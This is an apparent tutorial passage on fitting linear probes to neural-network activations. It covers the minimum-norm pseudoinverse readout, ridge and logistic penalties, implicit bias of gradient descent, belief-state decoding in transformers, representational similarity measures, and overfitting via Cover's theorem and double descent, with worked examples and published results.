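The proof also shows that we can find m by taking any least-squares readout and removing its null-space component. For example, removing the component of (1, 2, 0) along (1, 1, −1) leaves (0, 1, 1). If the n activations are linearly independent, the proof also gives the formula X⁺ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹, which only requires inverting an n × n matrix. In the example, (XXᵀ)⁻¹y is (0, 1), so the readout is zero times the first activation plus one times the second.

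The pseudoinverse can supply a readout without any fitting to labels if we know how features combine to form the activations. Suppose the activations are x = Rφ, where φ is a list of features and R is a known matrix with independent columns. Then R⁺x equals φ, and each row of R⁺ has the smallest weights of any linear readout that recovers its feature exactly. Gross and Rieser (2026), in *Theory and interpretability of Quantum Extreme Learning Machines*, use this to work out which features can be read from a quantum relative of reservoir computing. In language models R is unknown, so Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, first fitted a map from the words of simple sentences and their grammatical roles to the activations, then used its pseudoinverse to build probes for the subject, verb and object. These probes were largely as accurate as probes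 trained in the usual way.

### Two other routes to the same readout

Ridge regression adds a penalty on long weight vectors and minimizes

|y − Xw|² + λ|w|²

for some positive λ. Its version of the normal equations is (XᵀX + λI)w = Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. The matrix on the left always has an inverse, so there is exactly one solution. In terms of singular directions, ridge regression replaces each factor 1/σᵢ by σᵢ/(σᵢ² + λ) and gives null-space directions no weight. As λ shrinks to zero, the factors return to 1/σᵢ and the readout approaches X⁺y. For the two activations above it is

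w = (λ, 3 + 2λ, 3 + 3λ) / ((1 + λ)(3 + λ))

This is about (0.13, 0.63, 0.75) for λ = 1, (0.03, 0.94, 0.97) for λ = 0.1 and (0.003, 0.993, 0.997) for λ = 0.01.

The limit must be the shortest solution, which can also be shown without a formula. The ridge readout minimizes the sum of error and penalty, so its sum is no higher than that of m. Since m has the lowest possible error, the ridge readout's penalty cannot exceed that of m, so the ridge readout is never longer than m. As λ goes to zero, the ridge readout's error falls to the minimum. Every other readout with minimal error is longer than m, so the limit is m. Barata and Hussein instead start from the limit and use it to prove that every matrix has a pseudoinverse.

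Gradient descent reaches the same readout although nothing in its objective mentions length. It starts from some weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the squared error fastest:

w ← w + ηXᵀ(y − Xw)

where η sets the size of the step. In the example, starting from zero weights with η = ½, the successive readouts are

(0, 0, 0), (0.5, 1, 1.5), (0, 0.75, 0.75), (0.125, 1, 1.125), (0, 0.94, 0.94), …

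and they close in on (0, 1, 1).

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) explain in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* why gradient descent from zero converges to m. Each step adds Xᵀ times a list of n numbers, which is a weighted sum of activations, so w stays in the row space, where m is the only least-squares solution. A step size η < 2/σ₁², with σ₁ the largest singular value of X, is small enough to ensure convergence. Researchers call this kind of selection implicit bias or implicit regularization. *Iterative regularization for low complexity regularizers* (2022) argues that here it is "not so implicit", because if w is written as Xᵀa, the same steps update a by gradient descent on another problem, which is equivalent to finding the exact readout with the smallest weights.

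The result of gradient descent depends on its starting point, because the steps never change the null-space component of the weights. If it starts at (1, 1, −1), it ends at (1, 2, 0). In general, it ends at the solution nearest to its start, as Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) explain in *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint*. Software that starts from small random weights therefore leaves a small random component in the null space, which does not affect the fit to the data.

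Gradient descent still selects the smallest weights when it uses momentum or random subsets of the data, but Adam, a popular method that adjusts the step for each weight separately, does not. On its first step from zero, Adam moves every weight by about the same amount. In the example, that step goes along (1, 1, 1), which is not a weighted sum of the two activations, so it takes Adam out of the row space. Bartlett and colleagues add that rewriting the weights can also change which solution is selected. If each weight is the square of another number, and gradient descent adjusts those numbers starting from tiny values, it favours a small sum of the weights' absolute values instead of a small sum of their squares.

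The result does not carry over exactly to nonlinear probes. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) analyses models with one or two ReLU units. With high-dimensional data and suitable starting weights, gradient descent ended near the solution with the smallest weights, but with two units it could not reach that solution exactly.

### Logistic regression and the maximum margin

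For yes-or-no labels, logistic regression has no best weights if the classes are linearly separable. Once a readout puts every example on the correct side, scaling up its weights always makes every label more probable. Without a penalty, gradient descent therefore increases the size of the weights for as long as it runs. But the direction of w converges, and the predicted classes depend only on that direction.

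Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that it tends towards the maximum-margin direction. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, and the maximum-margin readout makes it as large as possible. With labels yᵢ equal to 1 or −1, this readout is the shortest w that satisfies

yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example

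The minimum-norm readout for labels yᵢ = ±1 is the shortest weight vector w for which yᵢ(w·xᵢ) equals 1 for every example xᵢ. The maximum-margin readout also minimizes the length of w, but it only requires yᵢ(w·xᵢ) to be at least 1, so examples can lie further from the boundary.

The least-squares and maximum-margin readouts can differ greatly. Suppose that the only "yes" activation is (1, 0) and the only "no" activation is (−3, −1). Least squares with targets 1 and −1 gives the weights (1, −2), because it counts an output of −3 for the second activation as an error of 2. The maximum-margin readout is (1, 0), which does output −3 for that activation. The two directions are 63 degrees apart, and the distance from the boundary to the nearest example is 0.45 for least squares and 1 for maximum margin. In other datasets the two rules agree. If (1, 0, 1) is the "yes" activation and (0, 1, 1) is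 the "no" activation, both give (1, −1, 0).

The logistic loss leads to the maximum margin because its penalty for an example shrinks exponentially as the example moves away from the boundary on the correct side. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary increasingly dominate the gradient, and the readout becomes a weighted sum of those examples alone. Unlike in least squares, the starting weights do not affect the limiting direction, because any initial null-space component stays the same size while the rest of the weight vector grows without bound.

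However, it fades slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that the weights grow like the logarithm of the number of steps, and that for almost all datasets the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks like one over that logarithm. Going from a thousand steps to a million only about halves the distance. A logistic probe with a tiny training loss may still point in a noticeably different direction from the maximum-margin direction.

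The growing weights also distort the predicted probabilities. When Soudry and colleagues extended the training of an image classifier from 50 to 4,000 passes through its data, the error rate on validation images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the network assigned more extreme probabilities to its remaining wrong answers. On a small two-dimensional dataset with one coordinate multiplied by 20, plain gradient descent approached the maximum-margin direction, but Adam had not reached it after two million passes.

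A vanishing penalty leads to the same direction, as it does for least squares. Soudry and colleagues cite Rosset and colleagues, who showed in 2004 that the direction of the penalized logistic regression weights approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty goes to zero. If the penalty stays positive, the readout generally does not have the maximum margin.

### When is the shortest readout a sensible choice?

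The pseudoinverse gives zero weight to directions the data never cover, though nothing in the data supports that choice. If the targets in the two-activation example really came from the weights (1, 2, 0), the pseudoinverse would still return (0, 1, 1), no matter how precise the measurements were. In general, it recovers only the part of the true weights that lies in the row space. Hastie and colleagues point out that, for a fixed number of inputs, the row space makes up a smaller share of the full space as the number of dimensions grows.

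One argument for small weights is that they limit the effect of noise. If every coordinate of an activation picks up independent noise of variance s², the noise adds variance s²|w|² to the readout's output. In the example, that is 2s² for (0, 1, 1) and 5s² for (1, 2, 0), so of all the readouts that fit, the one with the smallest weights is the least affected. This is a good reason if noise affects all coordinates equally.

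In *Quality of internal representation shapes learning performance in feedback neural networks*, Susman, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020) drove a reservoir network with a cosine wave and fitted a readout to reproduce the wave. In the linear version of the network, the activity stays in a plane, so the data fix only two of the hundreds of dimensions of the readout's weight vector. The researchers compared the minimum-norm readout with others that used only some of the units. All of these readouts were exact while the network received the true wave. When the readout's own output replaced the wave as input, the minimum-norm readout kept producing the wave stably in large linear networks, whereas the others made the network unstable more often the fewer units they used. The instability came from weight components outside the plane that aligned with the network's own connections. Random components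 would have been harmless, so the length of the weight vector alone does not explain the result.

The shortest readout also depends on the units of each coordinate. Doubling the third coordinate in the example changes the activations to (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2). The third weight now needs to be only half as large for the same effect, so the shortest readout relies more on that coordinate. In the original coordinates, the new readout is (−⅓, ⅔, 1⅓). It still fits both targets, but for (1, 0, 0) it outputs −⅓ instead of 0. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation, a common first step in fitting probes, also rescales the coordinates. Such rescaling would not affect the predictions if the data determined all the weights.

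Rotating the activations doesn't change the minimum-norm readout's predictions, because a rotation preserves lengths. This suits the residual stream, whose axes one can rotate without changing the model's behaviour. But stretching the stream along one axis could change the readout's predictions, even if one shrinks the model weights that read from that axis to match. The model would still compute the same outputs, apart from the effect of the rescaling step inside each layer.

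The treatment of the constant b also affects the result. Appending a 1 to every activation turns b into one more weight, so the pseudoinverse keeps it small along with the others. For the two activations in the example, the shortest solution is then (−0.2, 0.8, 0.6) with b = 0.6. Subtracting the averages from the activations and targets before fitting instead leaves b free to take any value, and the solution is (−0.5, 0.5, 0) with b = 1.5. On the activation (1, 0, 0), the readout without a constant outputs 0, the one with a penalized constant 0.4, and the one with a free constant 1. All three are exact on the two activations used for fitting, so those activations give no basis for choosing between them. Soudry and colleagues note that whether the constant is penalized or free also changes the maximum-margin readout.

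## How are the penalty, the cut-off and the fitting method chosen?

Plain least squares, a truncated pseudoinverse and ridge regression differ only in the factor by which they multiply uᵢ·y along each singular direction vᵢ of X. As before, the factor is 1/σ for minimum-norm least squares and σ/(σ² + λ) for ridge regression. A truncated pseudoinverse uses 1/σ for singular values above a chosen cut-off and zero for the rest. For three sizes of singular value, the factors are:

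| Method | σ = 10 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Truncated pseudoinverse, cut-off 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.099 | 0.5 | 0.099 |
| Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.00099 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

Ridge regression hardly changes the weight along directions where σ² is well above λ. It halves the weight where σ² equals λ and nearly removes it where σ² is much smaller. It therefore acts like a gradual cut-off around σ = √λ.

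The two activations from the previous section, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) with targets 1 and 2, have singular values √3 and 1. Ridge regression with λ = 1 keeps three quarters of the first component and half of the second:

w = ¾ · ½(1, 1, 2) − ½ · ½(1, −1, 0) = (1/8, 5/8, 6/8)

Suppose the activations (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) have targets 1 and 2. A ridge readout with penalty 1 and no intercept predicts 7/8 and 11/8, so the gap between its predictions is half the true gap. Dropping the smaller singular value instead gives the readout ½(1, 1, 2) = (1/2, 1/2, 1), which predicts 3/2 for both activations because they differ only along the dropped direction. The cut-off depends only on the activations, so it can remove the direction that matters for the target.

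### Why accept a worse fit?

Dropping a singular direction can reduce error when the targets are noisy. Suppose the targets come from a true linear readout plus independent noise of variance s², and the true weight along a direction with singular value σ is a. Least squares gets this weight right on average, but its estimate varies from dataset to dataset with variance s²/σ². Dropping the direction sets the weight to zero, which gives a fixed squared error of a², so it is better when σ² is below s²/a².

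For ridge regression, the average squared error in the weight is

(λ²a² + s²σ²) / (σ² + λ)²

which is smallest when λ = s²/a². Noisy targets and small true weights therefore call for a strong penalty. But the researcher knows neither s nor a, and a differs from one direction to the next while λ is the same for all of them. In practice, researchers try many penalties and keep the one that predicts best on data not used for fitting.

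### From discriminant analysis to the difference of means

When λ is far larger than every σ², the factor σ/(σ² + λ) is close to σ/λ, so the readout is close to Xᵀy/λ. If the averages have been subtracted from the activations and targets, Xᵀy equals nc, where c is the vector of covariances between each coordinate and the target. With a very strong penalty, the weights are therefore close to zero and point approximately along c.

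For a yes-or-no label, c equals p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), so the readout points along the difference between the two class averages. The tiny weights don't harm classification, because one can put the threshold halfway between the two classes' average outputs. Logistic regression has the same limit, because its curve is almost straight over the narrow range of outputs that tiny weights produce.

With no penalty, least squares on 0/1 labels gives the same direction as linear discriminant analysis, w = S⁻¹δ, where δ = μ₁ − μ₀ is the difference between the class means and S is the within-class covariance matrix of the activations. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance S, no other classifier makes fewer errors than this one with the right threshold.

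To see that the two directions agree, note that the overall covariance matrix is Σ = S + p(1 − p)δδᵀ, because the distance between the class averages adds to the spread. If Sw = δ, then

Σw = δ + p(1 − p)(δ·w)δ

which is a multiple of δ. So w also solves the least-squares equations, apart from its length. The same argument works if one adds a penalty to both S and Σ. Raising the penalty from zero therefore turns the readout gradually from the discriminant direction towards the difference of means.

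The choice of fitting method can have a large effect on accuracy. Suppose that the means of two equally common classes differ by 1 on each of two independent coordinates, and that the standard deviation within each class is 2 on the first coordinate and 0.5 on the second. The difference of means weights the coordinates equally and classifies about 69% of cases correctly. Discriminant analysis divides each difference by the variance on that coordinate, so it gives the second coordinate sixteen times the weight of the first and classifies about 85% correctly.

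That calculation assumes S is known. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, S has more than eight million distinct entries. Inverting it magnifies estimation errors along directions where the sample happens to vary little. The difference of means requires only two averages, so it can be safer when there are few examples.

### Reading belief states from small networks

Researchers have made these choices for belief states, for example, a kind of target they can calculate exactly. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. The belief state of an observer who sees only the tokens is the list of probabilities of the hidden states, given the tokens so far.

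Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the token that belongs to its new state with probability 0.85, and each of the others with probability 0.075. An observer with no information starts from the belief (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). After an A the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and if a B follows it becomes about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). In general, a token x changes the belief η to

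η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

where the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another. One can plot each belief as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty, and the beliefs that Mess3 can produce form a fractal pattern there.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next token in such sequences. It never received the hidden states or the beliefs. They ran all possible sequences of up to ten tokens through it and used ordinary least squares to fit a linear map from the final activations to the three probabilities. They applied no penalty, and with 88,572 sequences and only 64 dimensions, there was little need for one. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal closely, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

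The result held when Shai and colleagues fitted the map on a random 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the readout sent every activation to the centre of the triangle, so having 64 dimensions to fit was not enough to reproduce the fractal. The readout's error also fell as the network trained.

Another process, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or, required a different choice of activations. An observer can have 36 different beliefs about its five hidden states. No single layer of a transformer trained on this process gave a good readout, but joining the activations of all the layers into one vector did. Shai and colleagues explain that two beliefs can imply the same next token and still differ about later ones, so the network can discard the distinction before its last layer. Distances between the decoded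 beliefs matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, whereas distances between the next-token predictions matched them with an R² of 0.31.

The linear readout could have fit poorly here. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the exclusive-or task perfectly, but its belief states are not linearly decodable.

### A weighted fit with a cut-off

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) extended the method to four processes and four kinds of network. One was a transformer, and the other three were types of recurrent network, which read a sequence one token at a time and update an internal state. Each network had four layers of 64 units and read sequences of eight tokens.

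One of the four processes was Mess3. The other three have no exact hidden Markov model with finitely many states, but they have small models of a more general kind. A model with a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, can generate Bloch Walk, whose beliefs are points in a disc instead of a triangle. FRDN also has a finite quantum model. Moon has no finite quantum model, but a more general model with three dimensions generates it. The networks and their training data were ordinary, and "quantum" describes only the model that defines the target.

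For each sequence, Riechers and colleagues joined the activations of all the layers at the last token. They merged repeated sequences and weighted each one by its probability under the process. In their formula, A holds the activations with a 1 appended to each, Γ holds the belief vectors, and P is a diagonal matrix of the sequences' probabilities. The readout is

L = (P^½A)⁺P^½Γ

Multiplying each row by the square root of its probability weights its squared error by that probability. These weights add up to the same total for every sequence length, so in Mess3 the three one-token sequences together count as much as the 6,561 eight-token sequences.

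The pseudoinverse in this formula is a truncated one, with the cut-off at r times the largest singular value. To choose r, Riechers and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation:

1. Divide the sequences into ten parts.
2. Fit the readout on nine parts with each of 53 values of r, from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻³, and measure the weighted error on the tenth.
3. Repeat this until each part has served once as the test part.
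4. Take the r with the lowest average error and refit on all the sequences.

Trying different values of r takes little computation, because changing r only changes which factors become zero, so the same singular value decomposition of a set of data can be used for every r. The candidate cut-offs are all very low. Even the highest removes only directions along which the weighted activations extend less than a thousandth as far as they do along the direction of greatest extent. The networks ran in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, so some of what the cut-off removes is likely to be rounding error.

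The readouts matched the beliefs closely for all sixteen combinations of process and network. For Mess3, Bloch Walk and Moon, Riechers and colleagues also compared the angle between each pair of true beliefs with the angle between the decoded ones, in transformers and in one type of recurrent network. The R² was between 0.99 and 1.00. They repeated the analysis with the beliefs of a simpler model that uses only the last three tokens, and the R² ranged from 0.36 to 0.88.

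Because the final readout was fitted to all the sequences, a low error could partly reflect overfitting. FRDN has only two tokens, so there are at most 510 sequences of up to eight tokens, while the readout had more than 250 adjustable weights for each coordinate of the belief. The best safeguard is to compare with untrained networks, which have random weights. Their readouts had as many adjustable weights but much higher errors. On Bloch Walk, where a new readout was fitted at each stage of training, the error fell by more than 80% from its untrained level within the first 20 to 40 passes.

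Other studies of belief states have used different fitting methods. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a model trained on text with a built-in hidden variable, and a ridge regression fitted on 4,000 documents and tested on 1,000 more. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a linear probe recovered the beliefs about two processes that influence each other, with an R² of at least 0.992 late in training.

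Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, used no penalty even though they had fewer training examples than dimensions. They prompted six open language models, none trained for the task, with sequences of 20,000 tokens from a hidden Markov model. For each sequence, they fitted ordinary least squares on 1,000 late positions and tested it on 4,000 others. Activations in Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models, have 4,096 dimensions, so infinitely many readouts should fit the 1,000 positions perfectly, and standard software returns the one with the smallest norm.

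Across 40 processes, the held-out R² at the best layer was between 0.83 and 0.99, while readouts for shuffled beliefs did very badly. A penalty is therefore not always necessary, even when the data leave thousands of directions unconstrained. However, these targets had none of the labelling errors found in human labels, which are one of the main reasons to use a strong penalty.

### Tuning the penalty of a logistic probe

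Labels such as "sarcastic" or "hateful" are a different matter. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, tuned the penalty of logistic probes for six yes-or-no concepts in six language models. They fitted a separate probe at every layer, using 64% of the examples for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Standardize each coordinate with its mean and standard deviation in the training data.
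2. For each of 100 values of λ, find the w and b that minimize the average logistic loss plus (λ/2)|w|².
3. Keep the λ with the highest accuracy on the validation data, and the largest such λ if there is a tie.
4. Refit on the training and validation data together, then divide each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation to return to the original coordinates.

In the last step they also reduce λ in proportion to the growth of the dataset. The loss is an average over the examples, so a fixed λ would amount to a stronger total penalty on a larger dataset. For the same reason, one can't compare values of λ between papers without checking whether each loss is a sum or an average.

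The logistic probes needed a penalty because the training examples were usually linearly separable, in which case the weights of an unpenalized probe grow without limit. The size of the penalty also mattered. At the best layer, chosen on the validation data, the tuned probes averaged 86.6% accuracy on the test data. Probes with a fixed penalty of λ = 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, averaged 83.6%, and difference-of-means probes averaged 82.7%.

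These averages hide a large difference between concepts, as the results for one model, Qwen-7B-Instruct, show:

| Probe | Statements about cities | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned penalty | 99.4% | 75.2% |
| Fixed penalty | 99.3% | 69.1% |
| Difference of means | 98.8% | 70.0% |

For the easy concept, almost any choice worked. For hate speech, where people often disagree about the labels, tuning added five or six points. We would expect this from the formula λ = s²/a², although that formula is for ridge regression with independent noise.

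Gao and colleagues also tested how much the direction of w depends on which examples the probe is fitted to. They refitted each probe 20 times, leaving out a random fifth of the examples each time, and averaged the absolute cosine between pairs of the resulting directions. A score of 1 means that all the directions coincide. The median score across 18 combinations of model and concept was 0.90 for the tuned penalty and 0.81 for the fixed one. The difference of means was even more stable on average, despite its lower accuracy. These scores probably overstate the stability of all the methods, because any two refits share about four fifths of their examples.

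A simple model explains why a suitable penalty makes directions more stable. Split the fitted w into a part of length α along the true direction and a part of length τ at right angles to it. The cosine between w and the true direction is then α/√(α² + τ²). In a space with many dimensions, the right-angled parts of two independent fits are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the cosine between the two fits is about

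α² / (α² + τ²)

If two independent fits have a cosine of 0.81 with each other, each would have a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction. The penalty changes α and τ by different amounts. Gao and colleagues calculated both for an idealized case with Gaussian data and found that accuracy need not rise or fall steadily with λ, which is a reason to search for the best value.

The split between training and test data can change how methods compare. In one dataset of factual statements, the tuned probes beat a more elaborate nonlinear method by 1.9 percentage points when Gao and colleagues split the statements at random, but by only 0.01 points when they kept all the statements about the same subject together. Validation accuracy measures prediction, so someone who wants to change a model's behaviour by adding w to its activations may prefer to choose the penalty by the effect of that intervention.

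### How a penalty defines similarity between networks

The choice of penalty also underlies several standard measures of how similar two networks' activations are. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, start from a general fitting problem. With the averages subtracted from the activations, they choose the w that maximizes

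(1/n)y·Xw − ½wᵀGw, with G = aΣ + bI

The first term rewards outputs that follow the target. In the penalty, a limits the strength of the output and b limits the size of the weights. The solution is w = (1/n)G⁻¹Xᵀy, which gives each singular direction the factor σ/(aσ² + nb). Setting a = 1 and b = λ gives ridge regression, with the squared error averaged over the inputs. Setting b = 0 gives least squares, and setting a = 0 gives the covariance direction.

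Harvey and colleagues compare two networks by running the same n inputs through both and fitting a readout for the same target y in each. The outputs are K₁y and K₂y, where K = (1/n)XG⁻¹Xᵀ for each network, and their inner product measures how well the two readouts agree. They average this inner product over random targets whose values for different inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The average is the trace of K₁K₂, the sum of its diagonal entries. They then divide it by the square root of the product of the traces of K₁² and K₂², so that identical networks score 1.

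With a = 0, the result is linear CKA (centered kernel alignment), a popular similarity measure. With a = 1 and b = 0, it is the mean squared correlation between matched directions in the two networks, a measure from canonical correlation analysis (CCA). The two measures can give very different results because CKA weights high-variance directions far more heavily, while CCA weights all directions equally.

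Suppose that two networks' activations each have two singular directions, with singular values 10 and 1. If the networks share the pattern across inputs with the larger singular value, but their other patterns are unrelated, CKA is about 0.9999 and CCA is 0.5. If they share only the pattern with the smaller singular value, CKA drops to about 0.0001 while CCA stays at 0.5. Least squares can decode a quantity that follows this shared pattern equally well from both networks, but the pattern contributes very little to CKA.

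CCA has the opposite weakness. It gives 1 even for unrelated networks when there are no more inputs than dimensions, because least squares can then typically reproduce any centred target exactly from either network. Some researchers therefore use a mixture, G = (1 − α)Σ + αI, which moves from CCA to CKA as α goes from 0 to 1. This is the same remedy as in ridge regression, and researchers must still choose how large to make the penalty.

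All these scores average over random targets, most of which correspond to nothing a researcher would want to decode. For a particular quantity y, such as latitude, Harvey and colleagues suggest computing the agreement yᵀK₁K₂y directly. For targets of length 1, the agreement ranges from the smallest to the largest eigenvalue of ½(K₁K₂ + K₂K₁), so one can also calculate how much it depends on the target.

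## When is a good fit only the result of having many dimensions?

If the n activations are linearly independent, a linear readout can match any targets exactly, even random numbers. The pseudoinverse readout is then w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, which outputs

Xw = XXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y = y

for every possible y. The activations can only be linearly independent if n is at most d. So a probe fitted to the birth years of 4,000 people, using 4,096-dimensional activations, will usually get all 4,000 right. It would do just as well if someone had drawn the birth years out of a hat.

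A linear readout can partly fit random targets even when there are more inputs (n) than dimensions (d). Subtracting the averages leaves n − 1 dimensions in which the targets can vary, and the readout can match whatever part of the targets lies in d of them. For random targets, the average R² on the fitting data is therefore d/(n − 1). With 4,096 dimensions and 8,000 inputs, that average is about 0.51.

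### How many labelings can a linear readout separate?

For yes-or-no labels, chance fits remain common up to about twice as many inputs. There are 2ⁿ ways to label n inputs. The information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many of them a linear readout can separate, in work best known from a paper of 1965. An earlier report, Cover (1964), *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, already contains the count. For readouts without a constant term it is

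C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)]

provided that any d of the activations are linearly independent, a condition called general position.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives this by adding one activation at a time. Take a labeling of n activations that some boundary separates. If a separating boundary can pass through the new activation, tilting it slightly puts the activation on either side, so both labels are possible. Otherwise only one is. A boundary forced through a given point has one dimension less to vary in, so C(n, d−1) of the old labelings allow both labels, and

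C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1)

A constant term counts as one more dimension. The four inputs of the exclusive-or example have two coordinates and a constant, so a linear readout can fit 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labelings. It cannot fit exclusive-or or its opposite.

Dividing the count by 2ⁿ gives the share of labelings that a linear readout can separate. This share equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. It is 1 when n is at most d, and exactly one half at n = 2d. In high dimensions, it falls sharply around n = 2d. For d = 4,096, the share is about 99.9% with 7,900 inputs, 50% with 8,192, and 0.04% with 8,500.

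Probing datasets are often small enough for this to matter. Gao and colleagues checked whether their fitting data were linearly separable at each of 28 layers for six datasets. A linear classifier trained with very little penalty on its weights made no errors on these data in 152 of the 168 combinations of layer and dataset. Some runs had not converged, so Gao and colleagues treat the count as a diagnostic. It may be too low but not too high, because zero errors proves that the data are separable, and a run that stops early can miss a separation that exists.

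The statements about cities and the hate-speech examples were each separable in the fitting data at 26 of the 28 layers, but on new examples the tuned probes were far more accurate for cities than for hate speech.

Cover's count can overstate what a readout can do when the activations occupy few dimensions. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends the count to such data, where general position usually fails. If all the activations lay in a 500-dimensional subspace, the half-way point would be about 1,000 inputs, however large d is. But activations that are only close to a subspace can still be in general position, and an unpenalized classifier can exploit even tiny variation outside the subspace by giving it large weights.

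Even when a linear boundary separates the fitting data, the data can leave the label of a new activation undetermined. Cover calls an activation ambiguous if two boundaries that both separate the data give it different labels. For randomly chosen separable labels in many dimensions, nearly every new activation is ambiguous until the number of examples, n, reaches twice the number of dimensions, d. Beyond that point, the ambiguous share is about d/(n − d), so one in nine new activations is still ambiguous with ten times as many examples as dimensions. Cover notes that this calculation ignores any clustering of activations by class, which would make real labels easier to predict.

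### The error on new inputs

Suppose that the targets come from a true linear readout β plus independent noise of variance s², and that the activations are Gaussian. If n is greater than d + 1, the average squared error of least squares on new inputs is

s²(1 + d/(n − d − 1))

The 1 stands for the noise in the new targets, which no readout can predict. The other term comes from errors in the fitted weights. On the fitting data, the average squared error is only s²(1 − d/n), because the readout has fitted part of the noise in those targets.

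Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, credit the held-out formula to work by Breiman and Freedman in 1983 and prove a counterpart for fewer inputs than dimensions. If n is less than d − 1 and the coordinates are independent with variance 1, the minimum-norm readout has an average held-out error of

|β|²(1 − n/d) + s²(1 + n/(d − n − 1))

The first term comes from the part of the true readout that lies in the null space. When n and d differ by at most one, the expected error is infinite.

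For d = 4,096, |β|² = 1 and s² = 0.1, the formulas give:

| Inputs used for fitting | Error on fitting data | Error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 2,800 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 4.3 |
| 4,200 | 0.002 | 4.1 |
| 8,192 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 40,960 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Always guessing the average would give an error of 1.1. Between about 2,800 and 4,096 inputs, more data makes the readout worse, and near 4,096 its error is far above 1.1.

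The peak comes from the factor 1/σ in the pseudoinverse, where σ is a singular value of the activation matrix. When n is close to d, the activations barely vary along some direction, and the readout fits the noise by putting a very large weight on that direction. For Gaussian activations with independent coordinates of variance 1, the smallest singular value is roughly |√n − √d|. With d = 4,096, it is about 26 for 8,192 inputs and 0.8 for 4,200. *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2021) also attributes the peak to the smallest positive eigenvalue of the activations' covariance matrix, which is lowest near n = d.

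One can also hold the number of inputs fixed and add dimensions. Belkin and colleagues give an example with 40 inputs and 100 coordinates that are equally informative on average. The readout uses a random subset of the coordinates. With |β|² = 1 and s² = 0.04, their formula gives an error of 1.7 for 20 coordinates, 26 for 38, 1.6 for 60 and 0.67 for all 100. Researchers call this pattern double descent because in many models the error falls, rises to a peak near n = d, and falls again, although the first fall is missing in this example. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) describes earlier studies of pseudoinverse classifiers that found the peak.

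More dimensions do not always help. Belkin and colleagues find that if one adds the most useful coordinates first, the best readout uses fewer coordinates than there are inputs. They also cite a result by Hastie and colleagues that the peak in test error disappears with the best ridge penalty.

### Checking the formula on a published probe

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted probes for people's birth years to 4,096-dimensional activations from Llama-2-7B. They scaled the birth years to variance 1 and fitted least squares to 80% of the 8,000 names, or about 6,400. The mean squared error was 0.05 on those names and 0.38 on the rest.

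Emneby and colleagues do not compare these errors with the formula, but their numbers are enough to do so. The error on the fitting data implies a noise variance of

s² ≈ 0.05 / (1 − 4,096/6,400) ≈ 0.14

and the predicted error on new names is then

0.14 × (1 + 4,096/2,303) ≈ 0.39

This prediction is very close to the measured 0.38, although the published 0.05 is rounded, and values from 0.045 to 0.055 would give predictions between 0.35 and 0.42. Least squares on all 8,000 names had a fitting error of 0.067, which also implies a noise variance of about 0.14.

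By this calculation, birth year is more decodable than the probe's held-out R² would indicate. The probe's R² was 0.95 on the names used for fitting and 0.62 on new ones, but the best possible linear readout would reach about 0.86. Least squares would need tens of thousands of names to get close to that. The noise variance includes everything a linear readout misses, so it is not evidence that the recorded birth years were wrong.

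A ridge probe had an error of 0.27 on the fitting data and 0.28 on new names, so its fitting error was a much better estimate of its error on new names. Emneby and colleagues chose its penalty based on how interventions with the probe changed the model's output, so a probe with a different penalty might predict birth years even better.

### Why some targets need fewer examples

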